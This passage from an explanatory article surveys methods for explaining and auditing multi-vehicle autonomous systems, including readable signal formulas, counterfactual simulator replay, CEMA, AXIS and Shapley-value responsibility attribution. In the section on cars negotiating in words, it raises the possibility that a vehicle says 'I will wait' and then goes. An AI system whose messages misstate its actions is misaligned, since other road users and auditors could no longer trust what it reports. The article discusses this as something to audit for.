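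An engineer can see from the formula that it favours long queues and avoids sending cars into a full road. The engineer can also see a likely fault, that cars on a quiet side street could wait a long time. If one car out of 20 is waiting there, that movement scores at most 0.0025 and could keep losing to busier ones. Working out how a queue spreads through a network of junctions still takes a simulation. Liao and colleagues report that the formulas from their search did better than a range of other controllers in simulations based on real traffic data.

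In *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from a neural controller instead and look for a formula that imitates it. A language model proposes formulas, and automatic checks reject those that break basic rules, for example by giving a phase a lower score when its queue grows. The software then fits an offset for each phase at each junction and ranks the formulas by how well they match the neural controller and how well traffic flows under them.

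Across 35 combinations of road network and traffic, each with its own formula, average travel times ranged from 23% better than the neural controller's to 18% worse, depending on which controller the formula imitated and which phases it could choose. Both extremes came from imitating the same controller, EcoLight. Travel times were 18% worse when the formula could only keep the current green or move to the next phase, as EcoLight does, even though it matched 84% of EcoLight's decisions. They were 23% better when the formula could choose any phase, although it then matched only 48%.

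The formulas' average agreement with the neural controllers ranged from 40% to 84%, counting formulas that served several road networks. If a city kept its neural controller and used the formula to explain it, the explanation would give the wrong phase in 16% to 60% of decisions. The explanation would be exact if the city ran the formula itself. The formula also needs little computation, and one group of formulas used about 80 arithmetic operations per decision, compared with nearly 184,000 for the neural controller.

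The offsets are harder to interpret than the formula. At one junction in Hangzhou, the fitting gave two phases a bonus of 0.42 and another a penalty of 0.34. An engineer can see the penalty but not the reason for it, which a resident who always waits at that light might reasonably want to know.

### Cars that negotiate in words

Vehicles with language models on board can send each other messages such as "I'm turning left, please let me go first". People can read these without decoding, unlike the learned numerical messages in some research systems. *SafeCoop* (2025) lists transparency and easier cooperation with people among the advantages of systems that communicate in language.

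In *CoLMDriver* (2025), the cars negotiate in words, and another part of the software then turns the result into a path for each car. The paper reports a success rate 11% higher than earlier single-vehicle and cooperative methods. Cui and colleagues (2025), however, found in *CoopReflect* that language-model drivers struggled to coordinate when they relied only on step-by-step reasoning. They had the drivers learn by trial and error and discuss each run afterwards, then trained a single model on the lessons to make decisions faster.

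Hu and colleagues agree that these systems make intentions easier to inspect, but note that the evidence comes mainly from simulation and that delays and reliability are still open problems. A readable transcript doesn't prove that the messages determined how the cars drove. A car could send "I will wait" and then go, because separate parts of its software write the messages and control the steering.

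An auditor with the message logs could check how often cars do what their messages say. Suppose a car waits in 95% of the encounters where it sent "I will wait." If it also waits in 95% of the encounters where it sent no message about what it would do, the messages add no information about whether it will wait. The auditor can then test the receiving car by changing "I will wait" to "I will go" in a simulation. If the receiving car does the same thing either way, its decision didn't depend on the message. This is the same kind of test as correcting the named facts in the game of tag, and it needs a runnable copy of the software.

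### Choosing a method

The kind of description someone can get usually depends on their access to the system. An outside auditor who has only logs can draw a task diagram for one event or split recorded paths into pictures. Answering "when" and "why not" questions takes many runs, which usually requires runnable copies of every policy. Only a developer, or a buyer such as a city choosing its traffic signals, can insist on readable controllers.

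| Question | Method | Largest group in the tests | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did what, and in what order? | Task diagram | 9 agents, or 19 tasks | Every vehicle's task log |
| What has to happen before this car goes? | "Must" and "may" answers | 9 agents, or 19 tasks | Many runs, usually from copies of all the policies |
| Is this plan free of collisions? | Pictures without crossing paths | 30 agents on a grid, 3 with realistic motion | Every vehicle's path, plus control of the planner to get fewer pictures |
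| What will each vehicle do in a given situation? | Decision trees | Teams of 3 | Power to replace the controllers |
| What did each vehicle assume about the others? | Concept layer | Teams of 5 | Power to retrain the controllers, and true values for the facts |
| Why did this approach get the green light? | Scoring formula | 48 junctions | Power to replace the controllers |
| What did the vehicles tell each other? | Negotiation in words | Simulated traffic scenarios | Message logs, plus runnable software to test whether the words mattered |

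## Finding causes by replaying events with one thing changed

A task diagram shows what happened and in what order, but not whether the outcome depended on any one car. To find that out, an investigator can run the event again in a simulator, with the car removed or doing something else, and see whether the outcome changes. This is counterfactual replay, and it works like this:

1. Rebuild the scene from the logs, including the road, every vehicle's position and speed, and the software each one was running.
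2. Define the outcome so that a computer can score it, such as "no car leaves the junction for two minutes".
3. Run the scene many times with nothing changed, starting shortly before the event, and count how often the outcome occurs.
4. Change one vehicle's presence or action, let the other vehicles react, and run the scene just as many times.
5. Compare the two shares:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{change}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no change})$$

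Step 3 is needed even when the real outcome is known, because the simulator may not reproduce that outcome in every run. Suppose the junction jams in 60% of the unchanged runs and in 55% of the runs without car B. Removing B appears to lower the chance of a jam by 45 percentage points when compared with the real event, but by only 5 when compared with the unchanged runs. The other 40 points come from the simulator's failure to reproduce the event.

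### Why the other vehicles have to react

The simplest simulators use log replay, which moves every other vehicle along its recorded path and so doesn't need any of their driving software. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains a driving policy this way because the recorded human drive is a valid example only while the surrounding traffic moves as it did in the recording. But log replay is a poor choice for finding causes, because a recorded car will drive straight into one that the investigator has slowed down.

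*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often recorded traffic causes collisions because it can't react to the tested car. The study ran four driving systems through 656 pairs of simulated episodes. One episode in each pair used recorded traffic, and the other used traffic that brakes when something is in its way. With recorded traffic, 195 episodes had a collision that was not the tested car's fault, and 98% of these were rear-end collisions. With reacting traffic, only nine episodes did. Collisions that the tested car caused rose from 113 to 139, but this difference could be chance. Li and colleagues did not check their reacting traffic against real driving, so nine may be too low, but most of the 195 were clearly artefacts of the recorded traffic.

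The problem is worst when the changed car gets in somebody's way. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,636 scenes in which a car leaves its recorded path and others would have to respond. Log replay produced a collision in 83% of them. The scenes were chosen to cause conflict, so the figure would be lower in ordinary traffic. However, an investigator looking for the cause of a jam will mostly be making changes of this kind.

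Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, give a precise definition of what the investigator wants. If $\tau$ is the recorded event, $Y(\tau)$ its outcome and $Y_a$ the outcome if one agent had taken action $a$ instead, then

$$\text{total effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid \tau] - Y(\tau)$$

with everyone free to respond to $a$. They define a separate quantity in which all later actions stay as they were, and the two can differ a lot. In one simulated hospital case, a different treatment decision would have saved the patient with 82% probability. About 46% of that effect came from how the clinician and an AI assistant would have acted afterwards. They didn't test the method on traffic, but $Y$ can be any outcome, including whether a junction clears.

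The condition "given $\tau$" causes a difficulty that more data can't remove. Suppose human drivers at a merge brake half the time, whether car A waits or edges forward. In the event under investigation, A waited and driver B kept going, and we want to know what B would have done if A had edged forward. If half of drivers always brake and the other half never do, B would still have kept going. If half brake only when A waits and the other half only when A edges forward, B must be in the second half and would have braked. Both models fit the records perfectly. Triantafyllou and colleagues get a single answer by making an assumption that rules out some of the models, and they acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice. The question is easier to answer for an automated car, because an investigator with a copy of its software can run it in the new situation and see what it does.

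### CEMA: sampling alternative worlds

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a method called CEMA that explains why one chosen car did something. Instead of changing one thing at a time, it samples many versions of the event and looks for what tends to accompany the action. If a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, CEMA does the following:

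1. It rolls the scene back to before the lane change.
2. It predicts where each other car might be going and by what path, and draws one possibility for each at random.
3. It lets the chosen car's planner drive through that world, and records whether the car still changes lanes and how it scores on travel time, comfort and collisions.
4. It repeats this to get 100 worlds.
5. It compares the worlds with a lane change to those without.

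The comparison can explain the car's purpose and how the surrounding traffic affected its decision. If the biggest difference in average scores is in travel time, the car changed lanes to arrive sooner. To find causes in the traffic, CEMA describes each world with yes-or-no facts, such as "vehicle 1 slows down", and fits a simple statistical model (logistic regression) that predicts the lane change from them. CEMA reports the facts with the largest weights as the causes. Suppose vehicle 1 slows down in 60 of the 100 worlds, and the car changes lanes in 54 of those 60 but in only 4 of the other 40. "Vehicle 1 slows down" would then get a large weight. This ranking follows Quillien and Lucas's theory that people judge a cause by how closely it correlates with the outcome across the alternatives they imagine.

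Step 2 needs an adjustment, because CEMA can't detect a cause that is the same in every world. The predictor might give three possible paths probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0. CEMA adds 0.1 to each and rescales them to about 0.83, 0.09 and 0.08, so even the path that had a probability of 0 appears in about eight of every 100 worlds.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four simulated scenarios. In the first, another car cuts in and slows down to turn right, and the chosen car moves to the left lane. In the others, the chosen car enters a junction, a roundabout or a main road without waiting, because another car's behaviour shows it is safe to go. The causes CEMA found matched the explanations given by the planner's designers in all four scenarios. They still matched when the researchers put 20 vehicles in the first scenario, which produced 180 facts, most of them irrelevant.

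The method has limits when applied to a group. The paper describes the other cars as following paths drawn from the predictions and does not describe them responding to the chosen car, so the method may share some of log replay's weakness. CEMA also measures one of the facts, "slower than the chosen car", partly during and after the lane change. A car that changes lanes keeps its speed, which makes the car it avoided slower by comparison, so part of that correlation may be a result of the lane change and not its cause. Gyevnar and colleagues also discard everything more than five seconds from the moment of the question. That is sensible for a lane change, but in the San Francisco blackout the causes of a car's long wait could have occurred half an hour earlier.

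The user study had two surveys. In the first, 54 people watched animations of the scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. In the second, 200 people each rated ten explanations per scenario, drawn at random from a pool of five by CEMA and the 25 best by the human writers. CEMA's explanations scored at least as well as the human ones. Half the participants answered questions about their trust in autonomous vehicles before reading any explanations, and the other half answered them afterwards. Trust averaged about 1.5 in the first group and was 0.11 points higher in the second.

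That increase is statistically significant but small, and it is hard to attribute to CEMA because only about one in six of the explanations participants read came from it. Participants who rated CEMA's explanations highly trusted the cars more, but this may be because people who already like the cars rate explanations more generously. The reported results cover ratings and trust, but not whether participants became better at predicting what the car would do.

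### AXIS: a language model questions the simulator

Two years later the same group published AXIS. In Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, a language model chooses which changes to try. It has four commands:

- *add* puts a new vehicle in the scene, with a starting point and a goal.
- *remove* takes a vehicle out from the start.
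- *what-if* makes a vehicle carry out a manoeuvre, such as a turn, from a given time.
- *what* looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time.

In one example, a user asks why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane. The language model removes vehicle 1 and runs the simulator, and vehicle 0 stays in its lane. Next it puts vehicle 1 back and keeps vehicle 0 in its lane, which is less safe and less efficient. It then looks up vehicle 2, which was giving way, and rules it out as a cause. The model drafts an explanation after each result and writes a final one when it has enough information or after ten rounds. On average, it took about five rounds.

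The tests used ten driving scenarios with up to five vehicles, up to three questions per scenario, and five language models. For comparison, each model also explained the scenarios without access to the simulator. The table shows the scores without AXIS, then with it. Preference and correctness are scored from 1 to 5, and the last two columns show how often a judge who had read the explanation correctly predicted the car's goal and next action.

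| Language model | Preference | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.27 → 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 0.55 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.59 → 0.50 |

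Correctness rose by at least 7% of its starting value for every model. Goal prediction improved for four models. Prediction of the next action improved for two and got worse for three, and preference also fell for three. The scores are consistent with 22 questions per model, in which case a change of 0.14 in accuracy amounts to three questions.

The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5. It scored correctness by comparing each explanation with one the researchers had written. The researchers also used its preference and correctness ratings to pick AXIS's best explanation from several rounds, while a model without the simulator had only one attempt. Taking the best of several rated attempts raises the average even if the later rounds are no better than the first, so the gain in correctness is probably somewhat inflated. Gyevnár and colleagues say that the judge is biased, especially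 on preference, where it gave lower ratings to explanations that left out exact times and distances, which people might not want. They recommend a study with human participants.

AXIS did well when every vehicle was visible and behaved rationally. In two scenarios, the language models mostly ignored another driver's irrational behavior and never tried making a car act irrationally. In three others, a vehicle was hidden from view, and the models either missed its influence or assumed that every other vehicle was hidden. The failure to test irrational actions is a concern for robotaxi deadlocks, because the useful experiment may well be to make one car do something its designers would consider strange.

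### Asking about a group outcome

CEMA and AXIS both answer questions about what one chosen vehicle did. AXIS's formal definition of a question allows for the actions of several vehicles, but a blocked junction is an outcome that no vehicle chose. To ask about it, an auditor would have to change several things:

- **The outcome.** For each sampled world, CEMA would record whether the junction was blocked instead of whether one car changed lanes.
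- **The purpose.** Separate cars have no common score to compare. The auditor could compare the total delay, but should not present reducing it as something the fleet was trying to do.
- **The viewpoint.** AXIS gives its simulator the scene as the chosen car observed it. A group question needs the combined logs of all the cars.
- **The changes on offer.** AXIS's commands add, remove or redirect single vehicles. A group question also needs commands such as "add five remote assistants" or "give every car last month's software".

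The last change matters most in cases like the blackout, where adding staff could have shortened the wait but removing any one request for help would barely have done so. A language model that could only remove cars might try removing each car in the queue and find no cause.

A small example with invented numbers shows what the adapted method can do. Roadworks have left a junction wide enough for one car at a time. Robotaxi A enters from the north and robotaxi C from the south. They meet in the middle and stop, with robotaxi B behind A. Nobody gets out for two minutes. The auditor has the software of all three cars and runs each version 200 times:

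| Change | Runs with a blocked junction | Share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 | 82% | |
| Remove B | 158 | 79% | −3 points |
| Hold C back for five seconds | 22 | 11% | −71 points |
| Hold A and C back for five seconds | 162 | 81% | −1 point |

With 200 runs each, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to about eight points, so there is no evidence that B mattered. Delaying C prevented most of the jams, but delaying A and C equally prevented almost none. This suggests that A and C blocked each other because they entered at the same time. If so, an update that makes every car wait five seconds longer would be useless, but a rule about which car goes first would probably work.

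Log replay would have produced a different result. A would have followed its recorded path into the gap and stood there for two minutes whatever C did, so holding C back would have appeared to make no difference.

The table doesn't show how to divide the blame between A and C. One rule for dividing a joint effect is the Shapley value, which averages each car's contribution over every order in which the cars could have joined.

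The number of runs rises quickly in larger groups. Removing each of 20 cars in turn, and then each pair, takes 210 changes, or 42,000 runs at 200 runs per change. An auditor would need to choose which changes to try, and a language model could help with that choice.

### Checking whether an explanation is true

People can't reliably judge an explanation by how convincing it sounds. Without a simulator, GPT-4.1 explained a lane change by writing that the adjacent car had moved ahead, "creating space". That would be a good reason to change lanes, but the other car had actually cut in front and was slowing down. With AXIS, DeepSeek-R1's explanations received the second-highest correctness score in the table, yet the judge predicted the next action correctly only 50% of the time after reading them, compared with 53% without an explanation. The difference is too small to show that the explanations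 did harm, but the high correctness score didn't mean that they helped.

An auditor should therefore test the explanation, first by checking whether the simulator reproduces the real event when nothing is changed. In the example, it did so in 82% of runs. If it had done so in only 5%, the jam might have been a rare accident, or the simulator might be missing whatever caused it. The auditor would have to find out which before blaming a car.

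The investigator needs to know what happens when something is different, so a simulator that can only reproduce the event isn't sufficient. *ReactSim-Bench* points out that a popular benchmark lets the simulator control every vehicle and scores it on how closely it matches the record. A simulator can do well on that benchmark and still respond badly to a car it doesn't control. A better test uses other real events at the same junction, such as an evening when C arrived later.

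The choice of traffic model can matter more than the change under study. Many simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed to its distance from the car ahead. When Li and colleagues replaced their own traffic with a few cars driven by this formula, the outcome of about half of the episodes changed from collision to no collision or the reverse, though the replacement also reduced the amount of traffic. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Hagedorn and colleagues, in which planners scored worse and changed rank when learned drivers replaced the formula. *nuPlan-R* (2025) makes the same replacement in a widely used benchmark. Traffic that can only brake is especially misleading in a deadlock, because no car will ever back up to let another through.

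The appearance of the simulated cars can affect the result. *RECAST* (2026) found that the same camera-based planner avoided a collision in 22% of runs when the other vehicles were drawn one way and in 63% when they were drawn another way. An auditor who feeds simulated images to a car's real software should check that the software detects the simulated cars about as well as it detects real ones.

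A good explanation also predicts the result of a change that nobody has tried yet. The three changes at the junction fit the idea that A and C jammed because they entered together, but they fit equally well with the idea that C stalls whenever it enters the gap, whatever A does. In that case, holding C back would let A out first, so the run wouldn't count as blocked, and holding both back would cause the jam again. The two explanations predict different results if the auditor holds back only A. If the cars jammed because they entered together, C will drive through and the junction will clear. If C stalls by itself, it will block A as before. The auditor should write down these predictions before running the test.

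Random variation can also be mistaken for a cause. When Li and colleagues repeated their simulation without changing anything, 5% to 6% of episodes had a different collision outcome, so an effect of that size from a single rerun is not evidence of a cause. Simulators use a random seed, a starting number that fixes all their random choices, and an explanation should still hold when the seed changes. Gyevnar and colleagues used one seed for the results in the CEMA paper but confirmed them with several others. In AXIS, the language model adds more variation. In the seventh round, Llama tended to remove a vehicle it had not tested before and base its whole explanation on that result, without using any earlier ones. It mostly recovered in the next round.

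Finally, the auditor can compare the results of two methods. If CEMA ranked "B is close behind A" as a leading cause of the jam, but removing B made no difference, the correlation would probably have another source. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they share a simulator. CEMA and AXIS were both tested on the planning software IGP2, so an error in how it models other drivers could distort both sets of results in the same way. Repeating the analysis in a second simulator, preferably from a different team, would be a stronger check than using a second method in the same simulator.

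## Dividing responsibility among vehicles, operators and infrastructure

Replay can show that a jam would not have happened without a particular car. Lawyers call this the "but for" test. The test fails when more cars contribute than the jam requires. Suppose a narrow junction jams if at least two of three cars wait, and all three wait. If an investigator removes any one car, the other two still jam the junction. The test therefore assigns no responsibility to any of the cars, even though all three contributed.

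The problem comes from yes-or-no outcomes. In the invented blackout queue, each of the 300 requests ahead of a car added a little to its wait, so removing them one at a time gives small effects that add up to the whole delay. But 80 requests are enough to cause a stoppage event, so if that is the outcome, removing any one of the 300 changes nothing and every request scores zero.

### The Shapley value

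In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to divide a joint result. For a jam, it works by imagining that the cars join one at a time and assigning all the responsibility to the car whose arrival completes the jam. A car's Shapley value is its average share of responsibility over all possible joining orders. In the example, the second car to join always completes the jam. Each of the three cars is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

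Shares of responsibility can also be unequal, for example when car A has stopped across both lanes and would jam the junction on its own, while cars B and C would jam it only together.

| Order of joining | Car that completes the jam |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, B, A | B |

A completes the jam in four of the six orders, so it gets two thirds of the responsibility. B and C get one sixth each. The "but for" test would again give everyone zero, because A alone would have jammed the junction, and so would B and C together.

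The general formula for car $i$ in a group $N$ of $n$ cars is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is 1 if the junction jams when only the cars in $S$ behave as they did, and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the cars in $S$ join before car $i$. For car A, the empty group contributes 2/6, while {B} and {C} contribute 1/6 each. The group {B, C} contributes nothing because B and C jam the junction without A, so the total is 4/6.

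The Shapley value divides an effect among cars so that the shares always add up to the whole effect, cars that contribute equally get equal shares, and a car that never makes a difference gets zero. Triantafyllou and colleagues cite a 1985 proof that it is the only method that has these properties and also bases a car's share only on what the car adds to each group, never lowering the share when that amount grows.

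### What stands in for a removed car

Calculating $v(S)$ in a simulator requires a rule for what the cars outside $S$ do instead. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) compared three rules: the missing agent does nothing, acts at random, or copies the actions of another agent in the group.

The researchers tested Shapley values on two small games. In one, three predators chase a faster prey. When the researchers gave the predators different speeds, the Shapley values ranked them in the same order as their catches. In the other, six agents pick apples without stripping the trees bare. One agent's Shapley value was close to zero, and the group collected about the same 450 points without it. The method can therefore identify a member that contributes nothing.

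The rankings were coherent with all three kinds of replacement, but the values differed. In the apple game, doing nothing and copying another agent gave values 73 points apart on average. Heuillet and colleagues prefer the do-nothing replacement because agents that move at random get in the others' way. It would be a poor choice on a road, because a robotaxi that does nothing stands still, which is how these cars cause jams.

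The table returns to the junction where two waiting cars are enough, and shows how much the replacement matters.

| What replaces a removed car | Chance of a jam with all three replaced | Each car's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, its place is empty | 0 | 1/3 |
| A driver who waits half the time | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| A driver who always waits | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, half of the jam would have happened anyway, so only the other half is divided among the three cars. In the last row, there is nothing to divide. A company could truthfully report any of these numbers, so an auditor should ask what the replacement was before reading the shares. A human driver familiar with dark signals is probably a fairer replacement than an empty space.

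Heuillet and colleagues also warn that their values are averages over many games and can't explain a single game or action. An investigator can partly avoid this by replaying one event many times from the same starting point, so that the average covers only that event.

### The number of subsets

An exact calculation requires the outcome for every subset of cars. The number of subsets rises from eight for three cars to 1,048,576 for 20 cars. At 200 simulated runs per subset and one second per run, the calculation for 20 cars would take more than six years on one computer.

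An analyst can make this manageable by sampling 1,000 random orders of the 20 cars and working through each order one car at a time. This takes about 20,000 runs if a given subset always produces the same outcome, and it is enough to estimate each car's share to within about three percentage points at 95% confidence.

Heuillet and colleagues compared sampled values with exact ones and found an average difference of 5% for predators of equal speed. With unequal speeds, the difference was 8% for the two faster predators and 53% for the slowest, whose exact value was close to zero. Sampling is therefore better at finding the main contributors than at measuring a very small contribution. It is still slow, taking about ten hours on a desktop processor for five agents with 1,000 samples each.

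### Effects that pass through other agents

A car can cause a delay mainly by changing what others do. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) use three versions of an event to measure how much of an action's effect passes through chosen agents. In an invented example, car A stops in its lane, the oncoming car B also stops out of caution, and together they hold up a fire engine.

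| Version | Car A | Car B | Fire engine's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Stops in its lane | Stops | 6 minutes |
| A acts differently and B responds | Turns into a side street | Drives on | 0 minutes |
| Only B's response changes | Stops in its lane | Drives on | 1 minute |

In the third version, A does what it actually did, and B does what it would have done if A had turned off. The delay falls from six minutes to one, so five minutes of A's effect came through B's reaction to A.

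The later decomposition by Triantafyllou and colleagues measures the rest of the delay by starting the second comparison from the third version, which leaves one minute for A's stop itself. The two parts then add up to the full six minutes. If the second comparison instead had A turn off while B stopped anyway, and the fire engine could get around B in a minute, that would also save five minutes, and the parts would add up to ten. The split still depends on the order of measurement, because an analyst who measured the parts in the opposite order would give B's reaction one minute and A's stop five. The safest course is to publish all four delays.

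Neither paper tested the idea on driving. *Agent-Specific Effects* used a simulated hospital where an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. It looked at failed cases in which a different recommendation would very probably have saved the patient. Even when the clinician trusted the AI a good deal, in close to 40% of those cases there was a more than 75% probability that changing only the clinician's later responses would have saved the patient. An analyst who attributed the whole effect to the AI's recommendation would have missed the clinician's role.

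On roads, the third version may be physically impossible. If B had been right behind A instead of oncoming, "A stops and B drives on" would mean a collision. The method also relies on assumptions about chance events that records can't confirm. In a test with six agents moving through a network of points, getting one of these assumptions wrong sometimes made the estimates much less accurate.

The method can also assign no share to staff who act only through vehicles. In Triantafyllou and colleagues' delivery game, a planner gave instructions to two robots. When the researchers made one robot pick up a different object, the planner changed its instruction and the robot took a new route, but the method gave the planner a share of zero because only the robots could affect the world directly. A remote assistant who sends answers to cars also acts only through them, so a wrong answer that sent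 a car past a school bus would count entirely as the car's action.

In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) present a version of the Shapley value that needs only the agents' policies, not outcomes. One of its measures is how much each agent's action makes its teammates more certain of what to do next. The method could help when nobody has defined success. In a standoff, however, two cars can each make the other more certain that it should wait, so both could score well on this measure while neither moves.

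### Which actions count as causes

The methods described so far divide an effect among agents, whereas researchers who study actual causality try to identify which particular actions caused a particular outcome. The best-known definitions, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, extend the "but for" test by letting the analyst keep some other facts as they were while changing the action.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show how changing one agent's action while holding the others fixed can mislead when agents react to each other. In a standard example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only after seeing the antidote go in. The victim lives. If the analyst removes the antidote but keeps the poison, the victim dies, so the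 antidote counts as a cause of survival. But without the antidote, the assassin would not have added any poison, and the victim would have lived anyway.

The same mistake occurs in log replay, where the other cars follow their recorded paths even though they would have reacted. The 2022 paper's definition avoids such errors by accounting for what each agent knew when it acted.

The paper tests the older definitions in a card game with 12 actions. In most games, the Halpern–Pearl definition was wrong about at least two actions by the paper's standard, and the plain "but for" test was wrong about at least three. Correcting these errors changed the players' shares of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on how the shares were calculated.

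Those shares build on a rule that Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2004. In its simplest form, an agent scores 1 divided by the smallest number of changes, including its own, that would have prevented the outcome. At the junction where A could cause the jam alone, preventing it would have required two cars to move, A and either B or C, so all three score one half. The scores add up to more than 1 and don't distinguish A from B. The newer methods also count how many such sets of cars an agent belongs to. A is in two, {A, B} and {A, C}, while B and C are in one each.

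Under the simple rule, a car that made three separate mistakes, each enough to cause the jam, could get a lower responsibility score than a car that made one, because preventing the jam would take more changes. Triantafyllou and colleagues also require that an agent can't lower its own score in this way. Finding the causes is also slow, and *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses tree search to find them, a technique better known from game-playing programs.

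### A test on three crashes

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, did test the Shapley value on driving. They rebuilt three types of crash from an NHTSA catalogue in the driving simulator CARLA, and calculated each vehicle's "degree of responsibility" as follows:

1. Divide the road into cells one car long and one lane wide, and describe the ten seconds before the crash as moves between cells.
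2. At each step, choose a subset of the vehicles and give them the safest available action, while the others repeat what they did.
3. From the next step on, let every vehicle act as safely as possible, and calculate the chance of a crash.
4. Add up the results over all steps, divide them with the Shapley value, and rescale the shares to total 1.

| Crash | Shares |
|---|---|
| A car hits a standing pedestrian while another car drives alongside | Car that hit the pedestrian 1, other car 0 |
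| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle, with another car nearby | Turning car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, other car 0 |
| A car leaving a petrol station merges into a truck | Merging car 1, truck 0 |

The motorcyclist gets half the responsibility because either vehicle could have prevented the crash by stopping. The truck gets none because its only option in the model was to keep driving. If the analyst had allowed the truck to brake in time, responsibility for the third crash might also have been split evenly. In both cases, the share depends on what happened and on which actions the analyst allowed.

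Step 3 makes early mistakes less likely to count. Because every vehicle then acts as safely as possible, a mistake counts only if perfect behaviour by everybody afterwards could not have made up for it. A car that was speeding eight seconds before the crash would get no share of the responsibility for speeding if it could still have braked in time. Applied to the blackout, the method would probably leave out the hours in which the company could have suspended its service.

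Niu and colleagues also offer two shortcuts for larger groups of vehicles, but both would fail on traffic jams. The first keeps only vehicles that could have reduced the danger without any other vehicle acting differently. This is the "but for" test again, and it would discard all three cars at the junction where two waiting cars are enough to cause a jam. The second ignores distant vehicles, which is reasonable for a collision. In an overloaded queue, however, a request from across the city delays a car as much as one from the car in front.

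According to the study, its shares of responsibility leave out the law, driving conventions and the type of vehicle, and pile-ups would need further work. Its crashes involve at most three vehicles on a road of 8 to 12 cells, so they show only that the calculation works in simple cases.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a test that needs less computation on simulated collisions. The test keeps the other vehicle's path fixed and checks whether the tested vehicle could have avoided the collision by braking along its own recorded path. Steering might have prevented some collisions that braking could not, so the result is a minimum count of avoidable collisions. The test does not divide responsibility between the two vehicles.

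Some driving research uses "responsibility" in a different sense. In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) use it to mean how far a road user departs from its preferred course to accommodate others, which they estimate from a dataset of real driving. A car that swerves to avoid someone else's mistake has a high share of responsibility in this sense, so an auditor who read the figure as blame would blame the wrong road user.

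### Measuring emergence

The shares don't indicate whether an outcome needed a group at all. *MACIE* proposes a Synergy Index for this:

$$\text{SI} = \frac{Y(N) - \sum_i Y(\{i\})}{\max\big(Y(N),\ \sum_i Y(\{i\})\big)}$$

$Y(N)$ is the outcome when all agents follow their policies, and $Y(\{i\})$ is the outcome when only agent $i$ follows its policy and the others follow a baseline, which was random action in the tests. A positive index is supposed to indicate emergence.

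With $Y = 1$ for a jam and removed cars treated as absent, the index works well at the junction where two waiting cars are enough to cause a jam. No car jams it alone, so the index is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. The index works less well when A can jam the junction alone but B and C can do so only together. It is then (1 − 1)/1 = 0, because A and the pair each make the other unnecessary, and this overlap cancels out the pair's joint effect. An index of zero therefore doesn't prove that the cars had no effect on each other.

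The paper tested the index on four small simulated tasks with two or three agents, for 90 episodes in total. The task closest to driving used three traffic-signal controllers and produced an index of 0.335, which the paper interprets as a benefit of coordination. But the outcome of that task was a penalty of −4.53. When both totals in the formula are negative, its denominator is negative too, and a positive index means the group did worse than the sum of its members. The program may have used absolute values, which would avoid this problem.

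In the paper's results, all three controllers also did worse than random signal timing would have, with individual scores of −1.08, −0.54 and −0.71, although the discussion describes their contributions as positive. The traffic test is therefore weak evidence that the index can detect useful coordination on a road.

| Method | Tested on | Driving? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, Heuillet and colleagues | Predator and apple-picking games | No |
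| Actual causes, Triantafyllou and colleagues | Card game | No |
| Agent-specific effects and their decomposition | Movement through a network, delivery game, simulated hospital | No |
| Degree of responsibility, Niu and colleagues | Three simulated crashes | Yes |
| Synergy Index, *MACIE* | Four small tasks | Three traffic signals, no vehicles |

### Counting the operator and the infrastructure

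The players in the Shapley formula can include more than cars. In the blackout, the remote assistance desk, the dispatcher and the dead traffic signals all belong in the calculation. To include them, an analyst has to decide what "removing" each one means. Removing the desk could mean assuming that it answered every request immediately. For the signals, it could mean assuming that they worked normally, and for the dispatcher, that it spread the cars over more streets.

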